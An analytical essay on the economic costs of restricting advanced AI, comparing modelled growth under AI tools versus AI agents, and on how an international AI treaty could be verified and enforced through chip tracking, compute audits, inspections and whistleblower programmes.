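Sytsma starts from a standard model of economic growth, in which output depends on physical capital (such as machines and buildings), the number of workers, and the stock of ideas that makes each worker more productive. Researchers add to this stock, but each new idea is harder to find than the last, so economic growth can't keep speeding up in a country whose population barely grows.

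In Agent World, the formula for output is

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ωN)]^0.65

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work one agent does. In Tool World there are no agents, so N is zero and the number of workers depends on the population alone.

AI also helps produce ideas in both worlds. In Tool World, every human researcher has an AI assistant that raises their output by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, each agent can do research on its own and is equivalent to between one and twenty human researchers.

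Agents run on computing hardware, which the country buys with 0.3% to 10% of its output each year. The hardware gets 15% cheaper annually until it costs a hundredth of its 2025 price. This creates a feedback loop, absent in Tool World, in which more hardware runs more agents, the agents raise output, and the extra output pays for more hardware. After a take-off year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also lets each unit of hardware support more agents.

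Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs. Sytsma calls the take-off year "pure speculation", and his range for the number of agents that a unit of compute can support spans a factor of a thousand. He therefore ran the model 1,000 times, with a new random combination of values each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). In every run, both worlds start from the same economy in 2025 and continue to 2045.

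### What the simulations found

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size of the economy in 2045, where no AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. (Elsewhere in the report, Sytsma also describes it as "three times" and "nearly four times" as large.)

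An advantage of 3.8 points a year makes an economy about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and an advantage of 2.6 points makes it about 1.7 times as large. The average of 3.6 is higher than both because of a few extreme runs, some of which end with Agent World several orders of magnitude richer. If nine runs ended at 1.7 and a tenth at 20, for example, the average would be about 3.5. So 1.7 is a better guide to what the model typically produces, while 3.6 includes a small chance of a much larger gain.

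In about 2% of runs, Tool World ends up ahead of Agent World, but only by roughly 0.1 points a year. This happens because the agents in those runs are inefficient and there is too little compute to run many of them.

The gap also depends on how poor Tool World is. After 20 years of AI tools, its economy is only 3% larger than one with no AI, because the tools in the model help only researchers. An assistant that let an accountant do twice as much work would add nothing directly to output. Any machine that works by itself also counts as an agent in the model, whereas Aguirre's licensing scheme would allow autonomous factory robots as long as they were narrow. A real world of licensed tools would probably give up less than these figures suggest.

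### Putting a price on delay

Sytsma then asks how valuable Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be to make up for the lost output. They would have to be worth 2.8 times the country's annual GDP to a planner who hardly minds risk, but only 1.2 times to a very cautious one. The figure is lower for the cautious planner because much of Agent World's average advantage comes from the few spectacular runs, and a cautious planner gives less weight to those.

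He calls this a relatively modest threshold, and a calculation by the growth economist Chad Jones suggests why. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, more than a year's US GDP per person. At that rate, Tool World would be worth choosing if it lowered everyone's risk of being killed by AI by between one and three percentage points.

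The threshold is low partly because Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today. At 3%, it would count for 55 cents. Because most of the gap in output between the two worlds comes late, a government that cared more about the 2040s would want much more in return for giving up that output.

He also estimates how much a take-off one year earlier would be worth. This table gives the value in multiples of GDP at the start of the simulation.

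| Discount rate | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Median | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The table can also be read in reverse, as the cost of delay. At the middle rate, a year's delay costs 60% of a year's GDP, or about 5% a month, which for the United States is $1.4 trillion a month. Sytsma infers that safety measures that delay AI by about 24 months or more would cost more than the 1.2 times GDP that his most cautious planner requires.

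This inference is shaky. The calculation moves Agent World's whole path of output forward by a year and adds up the gains. The same formula gives about 0.2 for an economy growing at 2% a year with no take-off, because that economy would also gain from reaching each year's output a year sooner. So roughly a third of the median estimate comes from ordinary growth rather than AI.

The yearly cost can't simply be multiplied by the length of a delay either. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with today's race, though it might also be too short. Multiplying 60% of GDP a year by five puts the cost of such a pause at three times annual GDP, which is more than Sytsma's own figure for doing without agents until 2045, a far longer delay. The table is useful as a rough guide to the cost of one year, and its high estimates are more than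 ten times its low ones.

### Safe agents and a free transition

Sytsma calls his results an upper bound on the economic gains because all of these figures assume safe agents. His model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so it cannot show the value of Agent World after accounting for its dangers.

The model also assumes a smooth transition, in which people who lose their jobs to agents either find other work or enjoy their leisure, and there are no riots or votes for a ban. It assumes that electricity never runs short, although he cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, almost four times what they needed in 2022.

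*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) drops the assumption that the transition to advanced AI is free. It models an economy where AI improves fast, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little. Together, these conditions lead to an economic and financial contraction, whose depth depends on how quickly governments respond. Governments might well avoid these conditions, but the model shows that a restriction could sometimes save money in its early years, by preventing a slump or giving governments time to prepare for one.

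### What economists expect

Economists as a group expect much less from AI than Agent World provides. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, along with skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked how fast the American economy would grow if AI reached each of three levels by 2030. These are the economists' answers.

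| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth, 2025–2029 | Median growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review at the level of a good doctoral student and complete half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

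The slow case is a lot like Tool World, and economists expect the same 2.0% growth that Sytsma finds there. Almost all of their disagreement with him is about the alternative. They expect rapid progress to add at most 1.5 points a year to growth, which would make the economy about 35% larger after 20 years. Even Sytsma's typical run makes it about 70% larger. The AI experts are closer to him. By 2050 they expect growth of 2.6% in the slow case and 5.3% in the rapid one, a gap of 2.7 points.

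The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, gives the economists' reasons. New technologies such as electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. Power stations and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars may cancel out some of the gains. Some economists also allowed for war, social collapse or existential risk in the rapid case. The forecasts therefore include some expected losses from dangers that Sytsma leaves out, so the two sets of numbers are less comparable than they look.

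The economists may be too cautious. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data shown next to each question. Opinions may also be shifting. In a separate panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid case a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey.

Other estimates widen the range in both directions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases one of its scenarios on a Goldman Sachs study in which AI raises world output by 7% over ten years. According to the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The post disagrees with Jones and expects at least 30%. Growth is faster still in Plan A's story.

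Better forecasts of AI's abilities would probably not settle how much economic growth would be lost by restricting it. Karger and colleagues found that the economists they surveyed disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Two governments could therefore agree about which systems a treaty would prevent and still disagree about whether they would give up 1% of growth a year or 10%.

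### Medicine and science

Growth figures leave out much of what people fear losing. A cure for a cancer is worth far more to patients than it adds to GDP. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), arguing against Senator Sanders's call for a pause, lists medical breakthroughs among the main things AI development makes possible.

*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) replies that a well-aimed pause could keep most of these benefits. It argues that AI improves unevenly because each ability depends on the data and training exercises that developers pay for. A pause could therefore stop work on automating AI research and on long programming tasks while scientists kept using AlphaFold and its successors. The compute figures support this for AlphaFold itself, which took a fiftieth of the compute that the draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone use without filing a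 report.

The essay goes too far when it calls basically all scientific discovery completely safe. In the comments on *the costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader made a similar case for slowing only language models. Another objected that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would already threaten civilisation. A safe restriction would therefore probably have to slow some useful medical research.

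*ai risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that once AI can replace human labour, it will drive nearly all innovation, so a pause today resembles a pause in 1880 on electricity, which most other technologies came to need. If that is right, specialised tools like AlphaFold are a poor substitute for a general AI scientist. In Sytsma's model, too, the very large gains come from agents that do research on their own.

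But extra researchers speed up only the part of science that researchers do. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In medicine, testing is often the slow part. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year, even in an emergency. A hundred million AI biologists would produce many more candidate drugs, but patients would still have to take them for months or years before anyone knew whether they worked. General AI might also shorten testing by predicting which drugs will fail, but nobody can say by how much.

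### How the height of the ceiling changes the loss

A government that stopped AI at its 2023 level would clearly give up more benefits than one that stopped it at the level of top human experts. It is less obvious how the loss changes between those two levels.

In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, the share of work tasks that AI can do depends on the compute used for the largest training run, adjusted for the ability a model gains from using more compute when it runs. The share rises as training runs grow, until AI can do every task. In this model, a cap on training would mostly freeze that share. Companies could still buy more chips and run more copies of their models, but only for tasks that AI could already do, and people would have to do the rest.

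Those remaining tasks are the weak links that lead many economists to expect little growth from AI. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the main benefit of automation has come from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate greatly only if people automate the vast majority of these weak links.

Sytsma finds a similar pattern. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. In runs where they make up at least 90%, it grows more than 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. A country might not get the same increase just by letting more agents into its laboratories, because the runs with the most agents are also those where the random draws made agents cheap or very productive. But the result is consistent with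 Jones's conclusion that the biggest gains come near the end of the process.

If these models are right, partly relaxing a strict limit on AI recovers little growth, and most of the gain comes from removing the rest of the limit. A halt and a system of licensed tools would then have fairly similar costs, at least in GDP, because both keep people in charge of some necessary steps. This weakens the case that tools can provide nearly everything people want from AI, although tools may well be more valuable than the models imply.

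Plan A's ceiling would give up much less. An agent no better than an ordinary worker is enough for Agent World. In Sytsma's simulations, the number of agents each unit of compute can run matters most. The agents' skill at research also matters, but their skill at ordinary work matters much less. Most of the growth comes from copying agents, as in Plan A's story. A limit on chips or on the number of agents would do more economic damage than a ban on AI smarter than people.

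The benefits given up in a halt also depend on when it happens. Guthmann suggests imagining that developers first publish the parameters of a model such as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, and that teams may then update it each year with perhaps a hundredth of its training compute. People would still have a good deal of useful AI. The economists who expect companies to take decades to absorb new technology should also expect existing models to keep raising productivity long after training stops. Each new model that developers release before a halt reduces the benefits given up, but also makes the halt less safe.

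### Which benefits are lost and which are postponed?

A temporary restriction delays most of the benefits it withholds. Suppose an economy could have grown by 5.8% a year, as in the average Agent World, but a treaty holds growth to 2.0% for ten years. The economy ends the decade about 31% smaller than it would have been. If it then grows at 5.8%, it stays about six and a half years behind permanently, so people in 2060 live roughly as well as they would have in 2053 or 2054 without the treaty.

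Nobody gets those years of higher income back, but losing them is very different from never having the technology. The loss would be smaller if researchers made better chips or governments planned for unemployment in the meantime, since the economy could then catch up faster. If the restriction never ended, the gap would keep widening. Sytsma's threshold of 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP covers only the years to 2045, and it rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP when he lets the difference in growth continue afterwards.

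The timing of the gains favours an early restriction. In most of Jones's simulations, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to start pulling away, so the first decade of a treaty would give up little output directly. Jones adds that dangers may arrive sooner than benefits. An economy needs nearly all of its weak links automated before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one of them, for example by using a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system. The restriction would then give up the least output in the years when it protects people most. However, if the benefits come late, every year of delay also pushes back the most valuable part.

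If restrictions delay a treatment until 2040, a patient who dies in 2036 never benefits from it, even though humanity eventually does. Weighing such deaths against the risk of catastrophe requires comparing whole futures, which economic models of output don't do.

### Who would bear the loss?

People who are seriously ill or old would lose most, because they have the least time to wait.

The effect on poorer countries is harder to judge. The Cato Institute says that a pause would stop farming improvements that give people more food, citing smallholders in Kenya as an example. That depends on the terms of the pause. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, farmers could keep the AI advice they already get but would miss whatever better models might have offered. Cheap expert advice is worth most where doctors, teachers and agronomists are scarce. But a reader of *the costs of caution* asks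 why the companies that own these systems would care for the poor and sick, when existing cures don't reach everyone who needs them. Karger and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz arguing that AI concentrates profits in the most developed economies and closes off the routes by which poorer countries used to grow. Poorer countries could lose a lot from a restriction or benefit from one, depending on how widely the gains from AI would have spread.

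A restriction that prevented AI from raising productivity would also leave taxpayers with more federal debt. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) model a case in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the American economy. GDP is 5% higher after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty. After thirty years, federal debt is lower by 39% of GDP, which offsets about half of the rise in official projections. But they warn that much of the improvement comes from assuming that pensions and public services fall behind everybody else's income, which voters might not accept.

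People who own shares in AI companies, and in the businesses that would use AI to replace workers, would lose the most money from restrictions. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. They also expect AI to take about 10 million people out of the labour force. Many workers might therefore be better off with slower progress, at least if governments did nothing to share the gains.

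A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The economists expect the American economy in 2050 to be 25% larger with rapid AI progress than in their ordinary forecast. If wealth grows in line with output, the other nine-tenths of households would own 20% of that larger total, which equals 25% of the smaller one. Under the division of wealth in 2023 they would own almost 29% of the smaller one. Nine households in ten would then have less wealth in the richer country. (The comparison is a little unfair, since wealth may become more concentrated in the ordinary forecast too.)

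Governments could change this outcome. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds that the public benefit depends on how capable AI is, how much of the economy it can automate, and how much of the resulting capital income the state can collect. If the state taxed that income heavily or paid a dividend like Plan A's, nearly everyone would lose something under a restriction, whereas otherwise most of the lost income would have gone to people who were already rich.

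## What does enforcement require, and what does it cost?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give up more capable AI if it suspects the other of secretly building such systems. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well states can verify each other's compliance.

Scher and Thiergart's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), assumes that the cheat is a powerful state, willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on deceiving inspectors. They want verification to make a forbidden training run take such a state more than a hundred times as long. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, although most of the methods in the survey need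 years of research first, because access can replace technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed into a data centre can count the chips without any new invention.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to control. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Only ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines these factories need, and two or three companies dominate the market for the chips' special memory. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could trade chips fairly freely, because a chip lasts only a few years. But both the United States and China would have to approve any sale of the machines that make chips, because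 a factory could go on supplying a country that had left the agreement.

Some of these controls already exist. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander lists rules the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check their customers' identities as banks do, certify how well those customers guard the chips, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Joint control doesn't exist, and it would require Chinese inspectors in Taiwanese factories and American inspectors in Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues suggest handling Taiwan as nuclear inspectors do. Taiwan isn't a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United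 States.

Chips already in use are harder to control, because there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. Their low-technology solution is a registry. Countries would declare their data centres, inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and cameras and guards would prevent anyone from removing them. Scher and Thiergart think a registry is highly feasible within a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for the first declaration and requires an update every 90 days after that. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving a chip and could not scrap a broken one without a witness.

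*Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centres are impossible to miss and sales records would help locate many of the other chips. Nobody has tested this figure. Scher and colleagues give no percentage, but they judge that data centres with 100,000 H100s or the equivalent are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They consider it unclear whether sites with 1,000 would be easy to find, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

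Whether accounting for 98.5% of chips is good enough depends on the agreement. If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. This is tolerable under Plan A because legal data centres keep growing and soon far exceed any hidden capacity. Scher and colleagues argue that in a halt, where legal AI stops advancing, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

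Outsiders can check some declarations without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group estimates the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements didn't always match the activity on the ground. Satellites can therefore help catch false statements about a known site. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than rely on satellites to find unknown sites, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of them contain AI chips, and those that do can be hard to tell from the rest at a distance.

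Once the two countries have found the chips, they would gather them in jointly inspected data centres, which Plan A calls "whitesites". Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a large data centre could stay where it is and keep its private owner. Chips from small clusters might have to move to a bigger site, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do today. The 120-day deadline also applies to this step, and it looks ambitious because governments may first have to build facilities to hold the chips. Scher and colleagues mention starting with the largest sites, but this would give states more time to hide their other chips.

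### Seeing what the chips compute

Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show whether they are running an old chatbot, which the draft permits, or training a successor, which it forbids.

Inspectors could audit how a site uses its computing time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares every job, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the work to check the results. If they can account for all but 100,000 chip-hours, they have covered almost 99% of the total. But in the remaining time, chips running at half their theoretical speed could perform about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Over six months, gaps of that size would allow a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower limit requires more exact accounting, so a strict halt is harder to audit than an agreement with a high limit.

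Repeating the work also requires computers that both sides trust not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry written answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code. However, the method works only while training needs fast links, and researchers are working on ways to train across scattered sites.

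Scher and Thiergart also discuss putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record samples of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not built a secret way in.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

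| Method | What it needs from the inspected country | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and sample counts | Regular entry to data centres | Immediately |
| Registry of owners and locations | Honest declarations, or the power to check them | Within a year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Entry, but no access to code | After minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Temporary access to every chip | One to two years to develop, about another year to make and fit |
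| New chips that report their own location | Jointly checked designs and factories | At least two years, then more than a year to replace most old chips |
| Repeating work at a trusted site | A data centre that neither side can use for spying | After years of research |

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Alexander, who wrote the essay, had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, so he knows the field but also has a stake in its success. Scher and colleagues were less optimistic in late 2025. They repeated an estimate, by then more than a year old, that security features built into chips would take two to five years, because they knew of no significant progress since.

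Some of the work has begun. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, so that a verifier can later recompute the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that engineers could in principle assemble from parts already on sale and fit to existing data centres. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure the equipment was wired correctly. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* still calls for engineers to help build the taps. A first version seems possible in one to two years, but one that can withstand a determined government may well take longer.

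None of this shows what a legal model is being used for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one isn't being used for dangerous research. They didn't consider the second problem urgent in August 2025, when existing models seemed too weak to contribute much to such research. Military and intelligence agencies may also refuse any monitoring of their data centres. The draft would give them lighter inspection and more automated equipment, and acknowledges that other members could see this as unfair.

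The AI Futures Project has also tried to estimate how well all the measures would work together. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who is apparently a member of the team put the chance at around 10% that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being noticed. The estimate assumes the covert project has about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The 10% is best read as the opinion of people who have thought about the problem in detail.

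### Researchers and whistleblowers

Plan A regulates algorithms but requires companies to publish their research. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It divides restricted research into controlled work, which governments monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, punish those who break them, and run a secure channel for anyone who accidentally discovered something forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. A researcher's own government could watch the interviews to prevent misconduct.

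How much of this is practical depends on whom the agency has to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The leading conferences attract around 70,000 people, and millions know at least the technical basics of AI. An agency could get to know the 5,000 but could not follow the millions, and a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach to AI.

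The legal tools for controlling dangerous knowledge are old. Since 1946, American law has treated most information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. The courts have never fully settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A gentler precedent came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. An AI agreement could similarly pay researchers to change fields, and many would need that financial support.

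Whistleblowers could help enforce nearly every rule, because an employee may know about the code, the chips and the existence of a secret project. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents. Scher and colleagues would add protected reporting channels, financial rewards and asylum. These measures require laws and trust but no new technology.

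Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. With 20 employees, it would be about 18%. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government running a secret military project would choose loyal people and could threaten their families. An offer of asylum also does little for someone who can't leave the country.

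### Penalties and force

Fines and prison sentences can deter companies and individuals if their own government wants to enforce the law. When a government itself is suspected of breaking the rules, members of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then move on to unspecified "other means" of disrupting the forbidden work. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries outside the agreement. A state that never signed could therefore face sabotage or an attack for breaking rules it had rejected.

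Before it came to that, members could demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Executive Council approves these inspections. If its consensus rule applies to them, the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which, under the draft, are expected to do much of the checking anyway.

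Plan A relies on a threat that both sides make in advance. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls it "mutually assured compute destruction" and classes it as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under the chip rules Alexander lists, cryptographic software would eventually let either country halt the chips in any data centre at any time. Until that software is ready, data centres would need cruder kill switches or some other weakness that made them easy to stop. The plan leaves much undecided beyond this deterrent and open research. One of its authors, replying to a critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, said that nations would have to muddle through the rest case by case, and invited anyone with a better structure to propose it.

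*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that this leaves out most of enforcement. In its view, Plan A credits the United States with Chinese-style command over industry and China with American-style openness to auditors, although neither country has both. Outside evaluators can tell a regulator that a company is cheating, but they cannot supply the legal authority to punish it, a fair procedure for deciding the case, or public acceptance of the result. The objection applies to any enforced restriction but is especially serious for Plan A, which has to regulate very rich companies that are still advancing.

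### What nuclear and chemical inspections can teach

Governments hostile to each other have accepted extensive inspection under arms control agreements. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. American and Soviet inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed. Scher and colleagues, who collected these examples, point out that precedents show such measures are possible but not that they would work for AI.

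Chips are harder to monitor than many weapons, and a lost chip is hard to find because it emits no radiation and looks much like any other computer part. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors monitored former missile factories from outside by weighing or X-raying vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Inspectors can also measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside, but these measurements only provide clues about the work inside and don't prove what it is.

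A chemical weapons ban is also easier to verify because governments agreed to get rid of the weapons. Once inspectors have seen a factory destroyed, they have little left to check there. AI chips would stay in use under both MIRI's draft and Plan A, so inspections could never stop. Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison, since countries keep their reactors and the IAEA checks that they aren't making weapons.

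Even this comparison fails on one point, which is how many violations the world can survive. The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues believe even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. If they are right, an AI agreement with the NPT's record would be a failure. People who expect AI to develop more slowly and be less deadly could accept that record, and therefore much lighter inspection.

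The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. *A system overview* expects that the rules governments adopt for AI will also depend largely on what they can verify. Negotiators may limit large training runs because those can be counted, while saying little about more dangerous work that is impossible to count.

### Money, idle chips and lost secrets

Inspectors would probably be cheap by the industry's standards. The draft by Scher and colleagues has members of the Executive Council pay for its technical body but doesn't give an amount. If there were 700 AI sites, as many as the IAEA's nuclear facilities, and each had one American and one Chinese inspector present day and night, the two countries would need 7,000 inspectors, because keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. At $300,000 each, including support, a rough estimate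 of the total is $2.1 billion a year. At Alexander's price of $40,000 per H100, that would buy about 52,500 chips, roughly half the number in one very large data centre. The monitoring equipment, the research to develop it and the extra intelligence work would add to the cost.

Idle chips could cost more than the inspectors. Under the draft, any chips whose use inspectors can't adequately verify must be switched off, and the deadline for gathering them comes long before most of the new verification technology would be ready. A data centre with 100,000 H100s holds $4 billion of chips. If they last about five years, leaving them idle for a year wastes $800 million, and three such sites would waste more than all the inspectors cost. Governments therefore have a strong reason to develop the technology before they sign, or to accept weaker checks at the start.

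Alexander guesses that regulation under Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent". If, as he says, the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year, a 3% increase would cancel only about a month of that decline. His guess covers the rules on making, selling and housing chips, but not a halt, in which demand for chips would probably fall sharply because nobody could use them to train better models.

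Shareholders could lose far more than governments would spend, though Scher and colleagues do not estimate this loss. Adding it to the lost growth in the previous section would count some losses twice, because the price of an AI company's shares already includes the profits investors expect from future models. The American government might also have to compensate owners if it took their chips, since the Constitution requires payment for private property taken for public use.

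The loss from leaked secrets is harder to estimate. The draft limits leaks by having inspectors supervised, and Plan A has companies publish their methods anyway. Under either approach, the monitoring equipment could still be used for spying or sabotage. Software that lets China halt an American data centre after a violation could also let China halt it during a dispute over Taiwan, and anyone who stole the necessary codes could halt it too.

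### May researchers publish their ideas?

The sharpest dispute over freedom is about scientific speech. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who puts the chance of disaster at 98% objected that Plan A concentrates on large data centres while leaving researchers free to share discoveries. He expects someone to find an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and he thinks it would then be too late to regulate data centres. He points out that Google freely published the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic later used to build their success, and he believes most technical progress of the past 200 years came from people giving their insights away.

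He therefore wants penalties for passing on advances in AI. Only people with a security clearance would learn about these advances, after signing a document that made disclosure a serious crime. China and the United States would constantly have officials in each other's laboratories. Ideally he would go further and make it illegal to found an AI laboratory, fund an AI researcher or train to become one. He accepts that this would slow research drastically, and considers that most of the benefit.

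A Plan A author replied that such rules would have some benefits but would probably damage public debate about AI's risks. Outsiders can't judge a company's claim that its system is safe if they aren't allowed to discuss how it works. The author also thinks restricting speech is generally bad, but would consider harsher rules if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

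Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve if the dangerous algorithm were found anyway, since Washington and Beijing would both know it and each could run it without the other noticing. The reader answered that this would still be better than publication, though he expected extinction to follow within three years in 95% of such cases. He saw the main value of secrecy as delaying the discovery.

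This is consistent with his premises, since even a short delay is very valuable when disaster is nearly certain. But the secrecy he proposes would leave the most dangerous knowledge with the two governments best able to misuse it, and mistakes would be harder to correct because critics outside the laboratories could not see the evidence. The case for openness has the opposite weakness, because it depends on someone recognising a dangerous method and persuading others to abandon it before they have copied it. The transformer spread because it was useful, and a dangerous successor would probably spread for the same reason.

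### Would it be a surveillance state?

Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that governments regulate many industries this way without anybody noticing. He mainly compares the chip rules to those for medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register, submit to inspections and record their sales. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't led to tyranny. He thinks Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of regulated industries to the strictest 5%.

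Plan A wouldn't require anyone to register a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could use in secret. This could change if production of consumer devices reached about twice today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. The plan would then tax such devices through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. People would still own their computers but would have less control over what they run on them.

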